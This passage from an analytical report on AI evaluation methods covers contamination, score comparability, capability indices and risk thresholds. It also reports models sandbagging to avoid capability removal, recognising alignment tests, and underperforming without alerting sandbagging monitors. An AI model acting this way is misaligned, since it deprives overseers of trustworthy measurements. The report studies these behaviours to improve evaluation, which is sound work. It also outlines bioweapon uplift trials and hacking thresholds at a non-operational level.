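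Evaluators can also check whether a model reproduces text from the test. OpenAI recommends testing whether the model can supply details specific to a task before it starts solving the task. For example, evaluators might show it the first half of a question and ask for the rest. If it reproduces an arbitrary detail, such as a temperature or sample number, it has almost certainly seen the question. If it can't, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't seen the question, because it may remember the answer but not the wording, or may have learned the answer from a paraphrase.

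A third option is to write new items. Astra scored 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model's exposure to old software flaws might have affected the results, so it built another version from flaws dated June to August 2026. Such a test is useful only for a while, because models trained later may have read about the same flaws.

New items also don't stop an agent from looking up the answer during a test. The International Network advises evaluators to switch off internet access where it isn't essential. If the test is meant to represent an attacker with a search engine, evaluators could leave internet access on, block known copies of the test and review the pages the agent visited. Finding a general manual would count as normal research, but finding the answer key would not. Evaluators should also decide whether looking up the key counts as contamination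 or cheating, so they don't subtract the same run twice.

Contamination usually affects every run of an item, so extra runs don't correct for it. Evaluators should publish the score with and without suspect items and say how many items were suspect. A memorised answer may still help an attacker who has that exact problem, but it is poor evidence that the model could solve similar ones.

### Deliberate underperformance

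A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose, or "sandbag". Apollo Research looks for this by comparing a model's results on two versions of a test, only one of which gives it a reason to score low. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid having capabilities removed, so the method can detect the behaviour.

Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead the developer to remove the model's knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI's report on the model, GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in two variants of one test, with or without this incentive. In another test, it scored 99.6% despite an incentive to stay below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that didn't deliberately underperform on any of these tasks.

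Apollo also checked the model's reasoning for signs that it thought it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. In the test with the 99.6% score, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of the samples with the incentive and in none of those without it. In some samples, the reasoning described the test as a "sandbagging/deception eval". The model may have answered honestly because it recognised that its honesty was being tested.

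The published figures partly address that concern. If every sample counts equally, errors make up 0.4% of the total. Even if they all occurred in the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model would have been right in about 99.2% of those, so it didn't sandbag when it gave no clear sign of recognising the test. OpenAI did a similar check when comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated coding work. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model showed awareness of being tested.

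A model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of awareness in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Apollo warned that the lower rate could mean Sol was less aware, or only that its awareness was less visible. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that misunderstands what evaluators want could lower its score for reasons they never considered.

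Rates of evaluation awareness are hard to compare between reports. OpenAI's reports on three successive models give overall rates for GPT-5.5 of 22.1%, 43% and 27.7%. The rates probably differ because Apollo used different tests, checkpoints or effort settings. Evaluators should publish the rate for each condition, explain what counted as a sign of awareness, and give the model's accuracy with and without the samples that showed such signs.

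High scores like GPT-5.5's rule out substantial underperformance on those questions under those conditions. They can't show that the model would try equally hard on a test of bioweapons knowledge, or when it believed the consequences were real. The comparison also detects sandbagging only if it changes with the incentive. If a model could score 90% but chose to score 60% in both conditions, evaluators would see no difference.

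Apollo's test is also easier to interpret than most dangerous-capability evaluations because the model's ability was already known. When evaluators don't know what a model can do, a low score could mean either inability or sandbagging. OpenAI acknowledges that it would be difficult to tell these apart conclusively from the model's actions alone. Evaluators can look for odd patterns, such as a model failing easy questions on dangerous topics while answering harder questions on harmless ones, but a model that sandbags consistently might not show any.

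Reading a model's reasoning helps detect deliberate underperformance, though less than it used to. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model seemed able to do so without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging, but this doesn't show that it does so without being told. Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at extra-high effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. Because of this awareness and the short, three-day testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. A developer that reports a low score for such a model should disclose how well its monitors caught deliberate underperformance, because finding no sign of sandbagging means little if the monitors usually miss it.

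## Comparing results across model generations and companies

When a new model scores higher than the last one, the difference may come from the model, the test items, the settings, the grading or chance. Evaluators can tell how much comes from the model only if they have tested both models in the same set-up.

Suppose a company published a score of 40% for its old model. It has since improved the harness and raised the budget, and its new model scores 58%. To find out what changed, the company runs both models in both set-ups:

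| | Old set-up | New set-up | Gain from set-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old model | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| New model | 49% | 58% | 9 points |
| Gain from model | 9 points | 6 points | |

The headline gain is 18 points, but the new model beats the old one by only 9 points in the old set-up and 6 in the new one. There is no single correct way to divide the 18 points between model and set-up, because the new set-up added 12 points to the old model's score and only 9 to the new model's, perhaps by keeping notes that the new model keeps without help. The 6-point gain is usually more relevant for judging danger, since an attacker choosing between the models today would use the better set-up with either. Both gains need confidence intervals, preferably from paired results.

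The 52% is important too. If the company publishes only 40% and 58%, readers will think the old model, which may still be on sale, is weaker than it is.

### The SWE-bench Verified scores

Companies rarely publish all four numbers. For SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem programming test, they often changed the set-up between models without rerunning the earlier models.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For the Claude 4 models, it used all 500, removed the planning tool and switched reasoning off. That setup seems to have lasted until Opus 4.5, whose score was an average of five trials. Anthropic switched reasoning on for Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 trials. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, it went back to five trials, with default sampling settings and maximum reasoning effort.

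OpenAI was more consistent. From o3-mini until it dropped the benchmark, it used a subset of 477 problems. Whenever it described its method, it said it averaged four trials. Google averaged ten trials for Gemini 3, apparently on the whole set.

Some of these differences matter much less than others. Averaging 25 trials instead of five makes a score more precise but doesn't tend to raise or lower it. Readers can calculate a limit on the effect of missing problems. If an OpenAI model solved 80% of the 477 problems, its score on all 500 would be between 76.3% and 80.9%, depending on how many of the other 23 it could solve. Readers can't calculate such a limit for the effect of reasoning or a planning tool.

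The scores of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are therefore comparable, and so are those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. OpenAI's scores from o3-mini onwards are probably comparable with one another. But both the model and the set-up changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, and again between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In the table of SWE-bench Verified scores in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, only the scores for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 came from the same set-up.

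The number of attempts matters more when a company reports a vote, meaning it scores the model's most common answer. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI used votes of 64 answers for o1 and eight for o3. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If a coin toss settles ties, a vote of eight would be right about 71% of the time and a vote of 64 about 95%. By GPT-5, OpenAI had apparently stopped using votes and added tools, though it warned readers not to directly compare scores with and without tools.

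### Reruns, bridges and anchors

The best remedy is to rerun the old model in the new set-up, which gives the missing 52% in the example. But if the company tuned the new set-up for the new model, the rerun may understate what the old one can do. Evaluators could spend a few hours adapting the prompts to the old model and report this.

Reruns also cost money, so evaluators tend to be selective. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold, because models were increasingly hitting the limit, and reran a selection of recent, high-performing models. Rerunning only some models was sensible given the cost, but readers comparing a rerun model with one that was not rerun would be comparing scores obtained with different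 token budgets.

Evaluators who keep every answer can correct grading mistakes years later without a rerun, even if the model no longer exists. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the grader for one of the hardest problems and regraded the stored answers. The statement of another problem was wrong, so Epoch AI had to rerun models on it. It reran only those that had scored over 10%, so weaker models had no chance to gain the point.

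If a developer has withdrawn the old model and the set-up has changed, evaluators cannot test the old model in the new set-up. They can still estimate the new model's gain using a third model tested in both set-ups. Suppose the third model beat the old model by 5 points in the old set-up, and the new model beats the third by 4 points in the new one. The estimated gain is 9 points. This assumes that the change of set-up affects all three models similarly, and each comparison adds uncertainty. If each comparison has a standard error of 2.6 points and the errors are independent, the combined gain has a standard error of about 3.7 points.

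When the items change, evaluators can keep some of them fixed as an anchor set and compare the models on those alone. But a small anchor set gives an imprecise comparison. If two models disagree on 12 of 40 anchor items and the new one is ahead by 10 points, the standard error is about 8.5 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Anchor items also become less useful over time as models reach the maximum score or the answers appear in their training data.

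Each published score needs a version number that changes whenever the test items, grading or budget change. A chart should show a gap in the line where the version changes, unless reruns make the scores on both sides comparable. Euro NCAP, which has rated the crash safety of new cars since 1997, has updated its tests many times and states that ratings from different eras are not comparable.

### The correction of FrontierMath

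On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that corrected scores would follow once people had checked the flagged problems. The notice was good practice because companies were still quoting the old scores.

The corrected version came out on 12 June. It fixes 135 problems and removes 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models but their ranking stayed similar. The errors had therefore affected claims about models' mathematical ability more than claims about which model was best.

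Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, shows how misleading a comparison across the two versions can be. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new version. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored about 75% on the same version, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports. Both models used the same harness at maximum reasoning effort, so the like-for-like lead was about 13 points. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% on the old version in March, a record at the time according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Comparing that score with Claude Fable 5's would make it look like a gain of 50 points in three months.

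Even that 13-point lead is uncertain, because the new Tier 4 has 41 private problems and 13 points is about five of them. An exact test gives p ≈ 0.06 even in the case most favourable to Fable 5, where it solved everything GPT-5.5 did plus five more.

GPT-5.5 also scored 35.4% on the old version, according to OpenAI's launch table as reproduced by gentic.news. This matches 17 of the 48 private problems. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 Tier 4 problems that later needed correction or removal, then solved all 12 corrected ones, its score would have risen to 29 of 41, or 71%. Even in this extreme case, the corrections don't fully explain the rise to 75%, so chance, a higher effort setting or some other difference in set-up probably contributed.

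The correction left 203 problems unchanged, so older and newer models can be compared like for like on those. If the old answers still exist, anyone with access to them could calculate every old model's score on these problems without running any model again. Only 31 of the problems are in Tier 4, too few to detect small differences, but the 172 in the easier tiers would make a useful anchor set.

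### Comparing companies

Companies often compare their model with a rival's by copying scores from the rival's announcement. Each column of the resulting table may then reflect a different harness, budget and grading rule, even though the table looks like a controlled comparison. A fair table would mark which scores the company measured itself and give the source and date of the others. It would leave a cell empty if the only available score came from a different version of the test.

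Scores for the same model can conflict. OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini on FrontierMath (discussed in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*), but Epoch AI's own test gave a lower score. Epoch AI says the gap may be due to OpenAI using a more powerful harness or more compute, or to the two organisations testing different subsets, of 180 and 290 problems. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed to the gap.

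Independent testers can't always keep conditions equal either. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that staff ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because it kept timing out in the usual harness. It scored 31%, against a previous record of 19%. The change of method may not have affected the score much. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved six problems on the website and six in the usual harness, although only four were the same.

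Connection errors distorted another result more seriously. Grok 4 solved one of the 48 problems on Tier 4, a score of 2%, but eight other problems had connection errors, which usually count as wrong answers. If it could have solved all eight, its score would have been 19%.

The way an evaluation scores refusals can greatly change a model's ranking. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by Vals AI in which Claude Opus 4.8 answered any question that Fable 5 refused. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the pair scored 93% and came second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 56% and came 94th. Reports should not use either score to compare Fable 5's knowledge with a rival's, because the first includes Opus 4.8's answers and the second partly reflects Fable 5's safeguards.

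A company may also have better access to the test than its rivals. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 old private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. So far there is no sign that this access helped its models. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 it didn't, a difference that Epoch AI does not consider statistically significant. GPT-5.2 Pro showed a similar pattern.

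Unequal elicitation is harder to detect. A company advertising its model benefits from testing its rivals' models less thoroughly. A developer that wants to argue its model adds no danger beyond what is already on the market benefits from testing its own model weakly and everyone else's thoroughly.

An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by testing each model in both a standard harness and its developer's preferred one, and publishing both scores. The scores need clear labels, or readers will compare the wrong pair, as happened with the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra. Differences in how much effort developers put into their own harnesses would also still affect the scores from those harnesses.

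### Putting many tests on one scale

Rerunning two models in the same set-up compares them on one test. To follow progress over many years, evaluators need to connect tests of very different difficulty, because a test that is hard enough for today's models gives zero for older ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with a logistic model:

score = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−α(C − D)) )

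C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. α measures how quickly scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A computer program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the published scores. The method uses no information about release dates or computing power.

Comparing scores from different tests requires some models to have taken more than one of the tests. If model A scores 50% on one test and model B scores 50% on another, those scores alone can't show which model is more capable. But if a third model scored 80% on A's test and 20% on B's, then B's test is harder and B is probably more capable than A. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because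 those models provide few links between benchmarks.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach with different units. In the index's September 2026 table, Epoch AI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, with no interval for either, so these two models apparently fix the scale. A five-point lead is a quarter of the gap between them.

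Every other value can change when new results arrive. GPT-5 Pro had an index value of 150.29 in the September table and 151 in November, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro*, although the model was the same. The change is small, but so are many differences between leading models. In September, Fable 5 had 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1, each with a 90% interval about six points wide. Readers should compare only values from the same edition, and shouldn't treat a lead of a point or so as evidence of a real difference.

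Problems in the source data also affect the index. Ho and colleagues combined Epoch AI's consistent tests with outside results, many of which used different harnesses for different models. They fitted average scores rather than results on individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well.

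*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) also provides a common scale, but it rates the demands of each question on fixed scales instead of inferring difficulty from models' scores. It rated 16,108 questions and tasks from 20 benchmarks. Because the ratings don't depend on which models took the test, adding a new model wouldn't shift the scale. But inaccurate ratings would make the scores inaccurate, and the first version covers only text.

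### A general index and a specific danger

The single capability number works fairly well as a summary. Ho and colleagues found that their model's predictions explained, on average, 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. A specific danger could go unnoticed in the remaining variation. Claude models did better than predicted on programming and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

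Specialised versions of the index can reverse a ranking. In Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. Someone worried about automated programming would draw the wrong conclusion from the general index.

Biology scores could diverge even further from the index, because the benchmarks behind it probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. If a developer removed virology papers from a model's training data, its virology score might fall sharply while its index value hardly changed. Extra training on writing exploits could make a model much better at hacking with little effect on the index.

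A general capability index is useful as a check on dangerous-capability tests. Suppose a new model gains ten points on the index but does no better than its predecessor at troubleshooting virus experiments. The gap may reflect a real difference between skills, but the developer should first check for refusals, a poor harness, sandbagging or a test that can no longer register improvement.

### Saturation and the choice of starting point

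A steady improvement in capability produces uneven gains on any one test. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and o3's at 2.51. Their formula gives the following scores on four imaginary benchmarks with a slope of 5:

| Benchmark difficulty | o3 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 99.4% | 99.7% | 0.3 points |
| 2.0 | 93% | 96% | 3 points |
| 2.6 | 39% | 56% | 17 points |
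| 3.0 | 8% | 15% | 7 points |

The difference between the models is the same in every row. A developer that kept using the easiest test would report that progress had stopped, while one that switched to the third would report a large gain. Saturation may also explain why o1 and o3 tied on single-answer virology questions. Evaluators should introduce a harder test before the old one saturates and run several models on both, so that the two series of results overlap.

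The choice of dates can have just as large an effect. These rates come from successive record-holders in the September table of the index:

| Start | End | Points per year |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 3 |
| o3, April 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 7 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 27 |

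The second and fourth rates cover only six and two months, so a single release can change them a lot. The difference between the first and third is better evidence of faster progress. Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models, which have advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. Ho and colleagues used a program to choose the date and found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024. However, when they ran the same program on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Anyone who claims that progress has sped up or slowed down should therefore give the result for several starting dates.

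Companies also choose which earlier model to compare a new one with. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored almost four points higher than Opus 4.8 but about one point lower than Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Either comparison would be accurate. For safety purposes, developers should report a new model's results beside those of their most capable earlier model and the best model already available to the public.

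Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a large change. The index rose by 0.9 points from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, 1.8 from 4.7 to 4.8 and 3.9 from 4.8 to 5. The intervals of neighbouring models overlapped every time, so a developer could have described each release as broadly similar to the last. But Opus 5 was 6.6 points above Opus 4.6, and their intervals don't overlap. To avoid this problem, a developer can keep one older model as a fixed reference, rerun it whenever the set-up changes and report its score beside each new model's.

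## What a score can show about a capability threshold

Comparing a new model with older ones shows whether the danger is rising. But developers have promised stronger protections once a model reaches a capability threshold, and no test directly measures whether a model has reached it, so developers have to infer this from scores.

### From score to danger

The inference starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how. For our troubleshooting test, the threat model might describe a science graduate trying to grow a virus in a makeshift laboratory. The developer works out which capability this person would need from an AI model, such as diagnosing failed experiments, and chooses a test to stand in for it. The developer then uses the score to draw a conclusion about the graduate. A confidence interval covers only uncertainty in the score. If the graduate mainly needs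 help with a step that the test leaves out, a more precise score won't make the conclusion sounder.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, shows how tests can miss part of a threat. Its three automated tests for known biological weapons cover plans for acquiring a pathogen, knowledge of virology, and DNA designs that evade suppliers' screening. In a separate trial on new weapons, teams of non-experts found the model most helpful with delivery and dissemination, and least helpful with acquisition and production. Low scores on the automated tests would have provided little evidence about how much the model could help with delivery and dissemination.

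### Easy tests and hard tests

A rule-out result is a score low enough to count as strong evidence that a capability is absent. A rule-in result is high enough to count as strong evidence that it is present. Few tests can provide both. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model is dangerous, and can give it either an easy test or a hard one:

| | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
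|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy test | 98% | 60% | 41% | 2% |
| Hard test | 50% | 2% | 91% | 18% |

Failing the easy test is very strong evidence that a model isn't dangerous, because almost any dangerous model would have passed. Passing it is only weak evidence of danger, because most harmless models pass too. On the hard test, a pass is strong evidence of danger, while a failure is only weak evidence of safety. The percentages are invented, but they show why a developer hoping to rule out a capability should use a test that every dangerous model could pass, while one trying to establish danger needs a task close to the real-world activity of concern.

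The rule-out result is only as reliable as the elicitation. Suppose a faulty tool makes a model fail the easy test one time in five, whatever its ability. The chance that a model that fails is dangerous then rises from 2% to 15%.

### Setting the cut-off first

A developer that sees its model's score before choosing the cut-off for ruling out a dangerous capability can usually find a plausible reason for the cut-off that suits it. If the model scores 56%, a cut-off of 60% would appear to clear it, but a cut-off of 50% would not. If the developer publishes the cut-off before the test, readers know that the score didn't influence it.

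Many companies have not made such definite commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that explicit limits also let people see when a company weakens its standards.

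Written thresholds can change too. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to focus on whether a model could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since version 3.3 of the policy, a model has to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording may have affected the outcome. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on new weapons and materially improve their chances, and that finding would count for more under a threshold about assistance than under one about substitution.

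Anthropic was stricter on a test of designing RNA sequences. It used two cutoffs for notable capability, the 75th percentile of 57 human participants' scores and the best participant's score. When it found that other metrics distinguished better between recent models, it reported those too but kept applying the cutoffs to the original metrics.

### A score just below the line

Suppose a check of our 50-item test finds two faulty items, one of which the model had answered correctly. Without them, the model has 27 correct answers out of 48, which is still 56% and below the 60% rule-out line the developer set before the test.

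The score is below the threshold, but its 95% interval runs from about 42% to 69%. A model with a true success rate of 60% would get 27 or fewer right about 35% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% would do so about 13% of the time. The developer therefore hasn't ruled out the capability.

The whole interval would fall below 60% only if the model got no more than 22 items (46%) right. (A one-sided limit would allow 23, and is defensible because only the upper end matters here.) A score of 56% would be low enough only on a test with about 660 items. Developers should therefore apply the line to the upper end of the interval instead of the score. Otherwise, a dangerous model is more likely to score below the line by chance when the test is short and imprecise.

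Weak elicitation also tends to lower the score, and the interval doesn't account for it. If three of the 21 failures happened because a tool crashed, and the model would otherwise have succeeded, its score would have been 30 out of 48, or 62.5%, with a working tool. A developer that thinks a better harness or larger budget could add ten points should allow for that increase in advance. On this test, only a score of 17 or lower would then count as a rule-out.

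### When models pass the rule-out tests

The strongest models now rarely score low on the easier biology tests. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people seeking biological weapons, and released it in 2025 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's later threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns significant help to people with basic technical training.

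Mythos 5's results on the automated CB-1 tests were mixed. Anthropic had set a line for notable capability on each test:

| Test | Line | Mythos 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Acquiring a pathogen, task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Acquiring a pathogen, task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 (expert average) | 0.56 |
| Evading DNA screening by at least one method | 10 of 10 pathogens | 2 of 10 |

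Anthropic attributed the 0.77 to shorter answers that skipped small steps the rubric rewards, not to lower ability. That explanation is plausible, and it is the cautious one. The company describes these tests as only one indicator among several. It would have classed Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary, so the two scores below the line could not have ruled out that classification on their own.

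Automated tests now play an even smaller role in judging whether a model could take over AI research. Recent Claude models have beaten the best human scores on many of these tests, and Anthropic no longer bases its decision on them. It relies instead on its staff's experience of working with the model, the trend in a general capability index, and internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. It doesn't publish the internal measures, so outsiders can't check them. It does publish mistakes from a sample of 886 uses of Mythos 5, including 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact. A similar count for human engineers would make that number easier to interpret.

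For weapons, developers use expert red-teaming and uplift studies, which can reveal more than a written test but usually involve few people. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one uplift trial by Anthropic and none by the other six companies it covered. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources and Claude.

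Seven chemists with doctorates used Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift. With groups this small, a pass-or-fail comparison could reach statistical significance only if nearly everyone with the model succeeded and nobody without it did. If five of the seven succeeded and none of the three did, the one-sided p-value would be 0.08.

### A trial in a real laboratory

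*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, the laboratory study that CSIS cites. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a kind of virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

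The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

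The trial found no significant difference, but so few people succeeded in either group that it could not rule out uplift. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. On cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. They chose this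 analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a registered analysis. But it supports a fairer summary than "no effect", which is that AI probably helps with such tasks, though it may not, and is unlikely to raise the success rate more than 2.6-fold.

That upper limit applies only to these novices and these models. The novices started with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Fable 5 is more than 12 points above GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a trial with today's models could have a different result. Newer models may also make fewer of the mistakes that held the participants back, such as recommending the wrong DNA sequences.

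Better users might also get more out of the same models. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A real project would be harder than the trial, though, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A developer that cites the trial to reassure readers about a model released in 2026 should include that warning.

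The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which gives the preliminary views of the industry body's member companies, recommends that public reports mention limitations such as a study's statistical power. It adds that some experts want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a capability, so that outsiders can check the claim.

### The wording of Anthropic's conclusions

Small differences in wording can hide large differences in what a developer claims. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but admitted that it was hard to be fully confident whether a model had passed that threshold. This is a precaution, taken because Anthropic hadn't ruled those capabilities out. In July, it used "treat" again for Claude Opus 5, which it placed in CB-1 but not CB-2. In September, it wrote that it judges Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities,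 which sounds like a positive finding. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, it described the help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons as "limited", with some uncertainty. Readers of the summaries can't tell whether "limited" help falls below CB-1 or is the same judgment in different words.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Its strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease using Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist beat all three pairs with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without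 AI.

Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. But specialists could still have had an advantage that the exercise, with three pairs on each side, was too small to detect. The exercise also can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without the model, because everyone used it.

The evidence that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 came mainly from people who had worked with the model. They found that it seldom produced new ideas, preferred overcomplicated designs, and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic could not test the biological designs in a laboratory. It also gave less weight to impressive test results because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, an effect the company knows best from software engineering. This is reasonable, but Anthropic set no rule for how much to discount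 the results, and other experts could weigh the same evidence and conclude that Mythos 5 had reached the threshold.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 new filters for advanced biology, even though it had judged the underlying model to be short of CB-2. It kept the filters for Fable 5.1 in September, when it held its judgment about CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, recommends that the company develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger human studies and commission independent risk assessments. Independent assessments matter most when the judgment is close, as it is here.

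### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI's conclusions about GPT-6 Astra became more definite as evidence came in. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal.

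On 7 August 2026, after a few days of preliminary tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. That was a weak claim about what the model could do, but it led OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

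On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra met the threshold. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was limited evidence because of possible contamination. On the version with 20 newer flaws, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also exploited two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them.

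This is strong evidence that Astra reached the threshold, because it did much of what the threshold describes and experts could see whether the attacks worked. The threshold mentions "many" critical systems and every severity level, but the published examples cover only a few systems, so OpenAI had to infer that Astra could do the same elsewhere. That seems likely, since Astra had succeeded against such different targets.

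Biologists can't responsibly build a weapon to check whether a model's design works, so judgments about whether models can help make biological weapons will probably stay less certain than judgments about whether they can hack.

Concluding that a model has a dangerous capability also has drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's new safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

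### Are the tests too remote from real attacks?

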